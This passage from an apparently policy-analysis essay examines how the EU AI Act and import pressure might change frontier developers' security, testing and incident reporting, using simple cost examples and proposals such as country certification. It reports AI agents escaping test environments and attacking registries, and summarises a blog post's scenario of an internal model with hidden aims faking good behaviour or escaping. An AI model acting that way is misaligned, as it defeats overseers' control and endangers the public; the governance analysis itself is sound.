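A few days later, independent security researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw there. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received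 no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

OpenAI did not necessarily break the law. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require reporting, and the two unreported cases look much milder than the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI judged their seriousness itself, and the Commission could not question that judgement until outsiders had found the evidence. On September 16, OpenAI disclosed more cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster.

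### The Commission's requests

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. By then, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Mätzler says the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the requests two days later but did not name the companies. She wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, and how they protect the buildings and equipment that hold it (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She also asked about outside evaluators' access to models and how developers monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with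 copyright rules.

The questions about theft directly concern process standards. The Commission can fine a company that fails to answer them. It can also evaluate a model, require specific measures and fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales for breaking the rules.

By October the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Euronews' reporting that both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. On October 9, Virkkunen told the Act's panel of scientific advisers that the first requests had asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. In Dublin on October 14 she said the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules".

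Lawyers immediately questioned whether the rules covered the incidents, because both companies had been testing their models when the break-ins happened. The Commission had told MLex in September that internal use, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic had done, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

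Lagodinsky thinks the Act would need updating if the testing exemption turned out to cover models that escape. In his view, the danger arises once a capability exists, even if no company has released it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that the existing Act should already apply once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and acts in the real world. Uuk's reading fits the law's purpose better than its wording, because the provisions on models still depend on a model being placed on the market.

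The Commission may be able to avoid part of this dispute. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This approach would work best for models already on the European market, whose developers have a continuing duty to assess them. It would be much weaker against a prototype not for sale outside the company.

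Four months after the break-in at Hugging Face became public, European regulators were still relying on American companies to tell them whether Europeans had been harmed. In November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU had been affected and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

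Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. A formal case could eventually let the Court of Justice decide how far the Act applies inside a company's laboratory, though the companies might prefer to settle the matter by changing their practices.

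## Whether a foreign interest can change how models are made

An importing country can refuse to let a developer sell to its people, even though it cannot send inspectors into the developer's laboratory in San Francisco without American consent. Suppose a developer earns a profit of 20 a year in Europe, and a European process rule, such as stronger security for model weights, would cost it 8 a year. The developer keeps 12 if it complies and earns nothing in Europe if it refuses and loses the market. It should therefore comply, and would at any annual cost below 20.

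The developer would still have a reason to follow the rule even if American officials thought it wasn't worth the burden on Americans. The European Commission can also carry out the threat. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market since August 2026.

But instead of obeying or leaving, developers can make a separate version for Europe, keep the model for their own staff, or break the rule and hope nobody notices. A foreign rule changes how they make models only if compliance costs them less than any of these.

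### One model for every market

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) sets out the conditions under which the EU can regulate companies worldwide by regulating its own market. Bradford lists five in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021). The jurisdiction needs a large market, officials who can enforce rules, and the political will to make strict ones. The rules have to apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers. Finally, production has to be *non-divisible*, meaning a company does better by following one rule everywhere than by making a different version for each market.

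Frontier models seem to fit the last condition well, because a developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere. Suppose a European rule requires more care during training, at a cost of 8. Limiting that care to Europe would require training a second model, perhaps at a cost of 100, so the developer would take more care with the model it sells everywhere. If the rule instead barred models from answering certain questions, refusing them worldwide might cost 8 in lost customers, while refusing them only in Europe might cost 2. The developer would then add the refusals only for Europeans.

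Security is even harder to divide by country than training. A company that encrypted the weights on its European servers but left an identical copy unprotected in California would have protected nobody, because a thief needs only one copy. Bradford gives the example of a global merger, which two companies cannot complete in one country and abandon in another. If a developer secures every copy to comply with EU rules, people in Nairobi get the same protection.

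Technology companies make regional versions mostly by changing what customers receive. In June 2026 Apple held back its new Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU, with no release date. According to *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026), Apple said regulators had rejected all its proposals for complying with the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) had expected much of that law to have little effect outside the EU, because companies could cheaply behave differently in different places and might profit from doing so.

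ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that in 2024 Meta kept the Llama models that handle more than text out of the EU, but still offered a text-only model there. Meta offered the full models in Britain, even though British privacy law closely follows the EU's. The company suggested that it objected less to the law than to how long European regulators took to interpret it.

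One European intervention did affect training. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that X agreed to stop training its Grok model on EU users' public posts after a data protection regulator took it to court. X could leave out those posts and still use everyone else's, which satisfied Europeans because the complaint was about their own data. A similar Europe-only change would not address model theft, because Europeans need the developer to guard the whole model.

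| What the rule governs | Can a developer confine it to one market? |
|---|---|
| Features and answers that customers get | Easily |
| Whose personal data goes into training | Often |
| How carefully the developer trains a model it sells everywhere | Only by training a second model |
| How securely it stores the weights | Hardly at all |
| How it treats a model it never sells | Yes, if the rule applies only to models on that market |

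AI companies have rarely refused outright to sell in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate, about 26% in the EU. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across both markets to regulation, mainly data protection law. Delays became rarer over time, and none affected a publicly released model in the first five months of 2026.

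The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. That could mean developers find the Act easy to obey, but it is too early to tell because the study period ended before enforcement began. According to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers warned that enforcement might create barriers later.

Evidence that the Act has changed companies' behaviour is also thin. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that cited the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. But *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that among model providers, only the French company Mistral explicitly mentioned the Act in its privacy documents, while many still used the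 vocabulary of the EU's older privacy law. Neither finding is strong evidence of what companies do in their laboratories, because disclosures and privacy policies may not reflect changes in security.

### Models that never go on sale

Europe could make market access for a developer's other products depend on how the developer treats its internal model, even though the internal model itself has no sales to block. Suppose the developer earns its 20 a year in Europe from older models. If securing the internal model costs 8, the developer will secure it to protect those sales. If the rule would also slow the developer's research, at a cost of 30, the developer would give up its European sales instead.

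Such linkage therefore suits encryption and incident reports better than limits on research. It may also weaken over time, because as models get better at AI research, a company loses more by restricting their use and its European sales matter less in comparison.

The Commission already has a similar power over mergers. Siegmann and Anderljung note that it can block a worldwide merger if the companies have enough sales in the EU. Whether the AI Act gives it such power over internal models is disputed, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover models they never release.

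### If one importer refuses

California can make its air cleaner by refusing dirty cars, even if the manufacturer never changes its engines. Europe can't protect itself the same way by refusing a badly guarded AI model, because the developer can go on training the model for everyone else, and a thief can still steal it and use it against Europeans. Europe would lose access to the model but still face most of the risk. A ban is therefore useful against harms of production mainly as a threat to make the developer change its practices.

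The developer may not believe Europe's threat to ban the model. Suppose Europeans get 15 a year in benefit from the model beyond what they pay for it, and the rule would spare them 10 in expected harm. If the developer refuses to comply and Europe imposes the ban, Europe loses the 15 and still faces the expected harm of 10. A government might impose the ban anyway so that other developers take it seriously, but the loss would be large.

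In 2026 European officials were trying to get access to American models. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) describes their three-month wait for Mythos 5. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a bigger barrier to European access than regulation. Officials who are asking for a company's best model cannot easily threaten to refuse it. They have more leverage when developers want to sell ordinary products to European businesses.

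Each importer also has a reason to leave the threats to the others. Suppose the market worth 20 consists of five equal countries. Each is worth only 4 to the developer, so none of them could make it spend 8 on security. Three acting together would put 12 at stake, which is enough. But because of non-divisibility, the other two would be just as well protected without risking their own access to the model.

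The EU solves this problem among its own members by regulating as one market. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025) calls Europe the world's largest importer of digital services, which makes it the importer most likely to succeed alone. Brazil or Kenya would need partners, or have to hope that European rules protected them too.

A developer might also promise to follow the rule and then break it. If importers have a 30% chance of finding out, and would then shut it out of a market worth 20, its expected loss is 6, less than the 8 it would save. Cheating becomes unprofitable only when the chance of detection is above 40%. So far, European regulators have learned about incidents in American laboratories mostly from the companies themselves or from independent researchers, so the chance may well be below 40%.

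Fines are a weak substitute for detection. In an earlier example, a developer gained $10 billion by skipping a month of security work. The AI Act's maximum fine is generally 3% of worldwide sales, so even if punishment were certain, the fine would cancel that gain only for a company with annual sales above $333 billion. Independent auditors could make detection more likely. American developers have promised the US government that they will hire them, and an importer could require the audit results as a condition of access.

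### When duties begin at release

Many governments want companies to test models before releasing them. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, calls this the strongest point of agreement among the major powers. But a developer can delay the test by delaying the release, and its staff can keep using the model in the meantime. If a company would normally use a model internally for two months before release and the test takes two more, the internal period doubles, and a thief who steals the weights early gets a longer lead over the public.

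AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, argues that delay can increase the risk of catastrophe. It warns that an internal model with hidden aims could build a more capable successor that shares them. By the time the company tests the successor for release, the successor might be able to fake good behaviour, manoeuvre politically for its own release, or escape. Competition would also push the company to release it. The test would come too late, because the decisive mistake would already have happened during internal use.

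Delay also leaves the public and most outside researchers with an outdated idea of what AI can do and less time to prepare, while only a few people inside the company can use the best models. If a model can nearly automate AI research, the author would prefer that the company release it publicly before using it for that research.

The author discusses several good arguments against early release. Keeping a model from the public also keeps it from criminals while defenders prepare, which probably reduces the danger in the short term. Public release helps rivals, who can use the model in their own research or train cheaper imitations on its answers, and the author thinks this may be the biggest drawback of early release. Delaying release could also be a political first step towards slowing development itself. The author still leans towards early release but is "far from confident".

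The post names the AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that could widen the gap between internal and public models. That is only partly fair, because all three also cover some of what happens before release. Anthropic itself chose the longest recent release delay, for Mythos Preview.

A regulator can avoid giving developers a reason to delay release by starting their duties when staff begin to use a model. That is easier for California than for the EU, because California has authority over the company whether or not it sells the model. If the EU applies strict duties only to models on its market, it gives developers one more reason not to release their strongest models there.

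### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a scheme that would address several of these obstacles. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards, check whether each country's regulators enforced them, and certify countries rather than companies. Participating states would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell that country specialised chips.

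Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. If American officials decide that a country's oversight falls short of the agency's standards, they can stop that country's airlines, even those with safe aircraft, from operating in the United States. China and the EU have adopted related policies.

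For AI, Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train or release a model above a certain size, and would have to tell its own government beforehand about the data, training method and hardware. The company itself would need a second licence, which would depend partly on how good its security is. Large data centres would need a third, and could not supply computing power to unlicensed developers. Small countries could ask the new organisation to monitor companies for them.

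Because the licence would be required before training, it would cover models that the developer never meant to sell. The linkage would extend across the whole economy, because if the United States failed to enforce such licensing, it could lose its certificate and, as a result, foreign sales of American AI and of other goods made using AI.

To prevent free-riding, participating states could make enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from uncertified producers would lose its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets. In the example of five countries worth 4 each, a developer that refused to comply would lose markets worth 20, while complying would cost it 8. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade. If two of the five countries left, the remaining markets would be worth 12, still more than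 the cost of complying, but if three left, the remaining 8 would only equal it.

Certification would do less to reduce secrecy. National regulators would inspect the developers, and the international organisation would inspect the regulators. This would help protect technical secrets, which governments worry about partly because some countries seem to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to learn about nuclear technology. But foreigners would have to rely on American officials to tell them what happens in American laboratories. Trager and colleagues expect leading countries to withhold some information even when sharing it would help set better standards.

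The import ban would be hard to enforce. Inspecting a car would not show whether an AI model helped design it, just as inspecting a circuit board did not show whether CFCs were used to make it. Customs officers would therefore need reliable records from every manufacturer in the supply chain.

A bigger difficulty is that the ban would have to threaten the United States. Few countries could easily manage without American AI, let alone everything that companies have made with its help, whereas the United States can do without the airlines of most countries that fail its safety checks. The scheme also leaves out AI that governments build for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work, so a government could move its most dangerous project into that category.

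### Objections to certification

Exporters would probably call such a ban protectionist. Bradford rejects that charge against EU competition cases because they have mostly benefited other American companies. Her defence would be harder to apply to a ban on a whole country's AI, because the ban would help every local competitor.

Trager and colleagues think the ban could survive a challenge at the WTO, particularly if it enforced agreed international standards. WTO judges would consider how important the ban's purpose was, how much the ban contributed to it, how severely it restricted trade, and whether a milder alternative was reasonably available. That contribution looks doubtful if American companies would continue training for customers at home. The ban would also hurt a careful developer in an uncertified country along with its careless neighbours, as happened to shrimp boats that used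 turtle excluder devices and still lost their American customers.

The proposal partly addresses worries about sovereignty by letting each country choose how to meet the standards. Trager and colleagues also consider letting a leading state directly monitor companies abroad, but admit that this would be controversial and might make the international certificate less attractive.

Unequal power is harder to deal with, because leading AI countries might join only if they got extra influence, such as the board seats that the IAEA reserves for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Poorer countries could then have to ban useful imports under rules they had little part in writing. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) already describes the mandatory adoption of EU-style digital rules as "regulatory imperialism" that raises costs for local firms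 and limits their use of technology. But stolen or escaped models can harm poorer countries too, and those countries now have almost no say in how American companies guard their models, so even a minor seat on the board might be an improvement.

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to settle the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. More than three years after their proposal, no such organisation appears to exist. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores a related plan in which countries without certified AI regulation could not import advanced chips. Chips are physical goods, and many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies, so an import ban on chips would be easier to enforce than a ban on everything made with AI. However, it would give power to the countries that control the chips, and a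 country that only buys AI would have nothing to withhold.

GCSP more modestly recommends that governments agree on a few tools that work together, such as a common threshold for which models need scrutiny and a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. These would help importers find out about harm, but would not force a reluctant developer or its government to prevent it.

### Similar rules in California, New York and Brussels

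If foreign pressure changes how companies make models, one might expect the law of the developer's own country to change too. According to Bradford, companies that already follow EU rules may lobby for the same rules at home, and governments may use European law as a template.

California, New York and the EU do ask for similar things. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* sets out a single kind of report on internal use that a developer could submit under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The details differ:

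| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Law | Law, in force from the start of 2027 | Voluntary way to meet duties under the AI Act |
| Training calculations that bring a model into scope | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵, under the AI Act |
| Internal use | Risk plan and report | Risk plan and report | Risk plan and report |
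| Serious incidents | Company must report them | Report within about 72 hours | Two days for the worst disruption of critical infrastructure |

The timing allows for European influence, since the Code appeared in July 2025 and California's governor signed SB 53 that September. But the two American laws resemble each other more closely than either resembles the European rules, and their threshold is ten times the EU's, so any borrowing by California's legislators was partial.

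Few other countries have copied the AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as an imitator and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Yet rules on the most dangerous models have appeared in countries with very different politics. A GCSP commentary cites testing requirements and incident reporting in China and the United Arab Emirates, and a South Korean threshold of roughly 10²⁶ calculations. It describes these rules as "emerging independently" from shared fears about cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. But it does not trace how each government drafted its rules, and officials can read other countries' laws, so the rules may have influenced one another.

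CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* offers another explanation, in which governments and companies shaped each other's ideas. Developers had voluntary safety frameworks, and lawmakers could turn those familiar practices into legal duties. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic would then write similar rules because they were regulating the same few companies.

Common causes explain this evidence better than pressure from importers. Drafting records that cite the Code would be better evidence of foreign influence, as would lobbying by companies that wanted their American rivals to bear the same costs. European rules may still have made the American laws easier to pass. Once a developer has written a report on internal use for the EU, sending much the same report to California takes little extra work, so the developer has less reason to fight a law that requires one. It would have no such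 reason to accept an expensive new security requirement that the EU had not already imposed.
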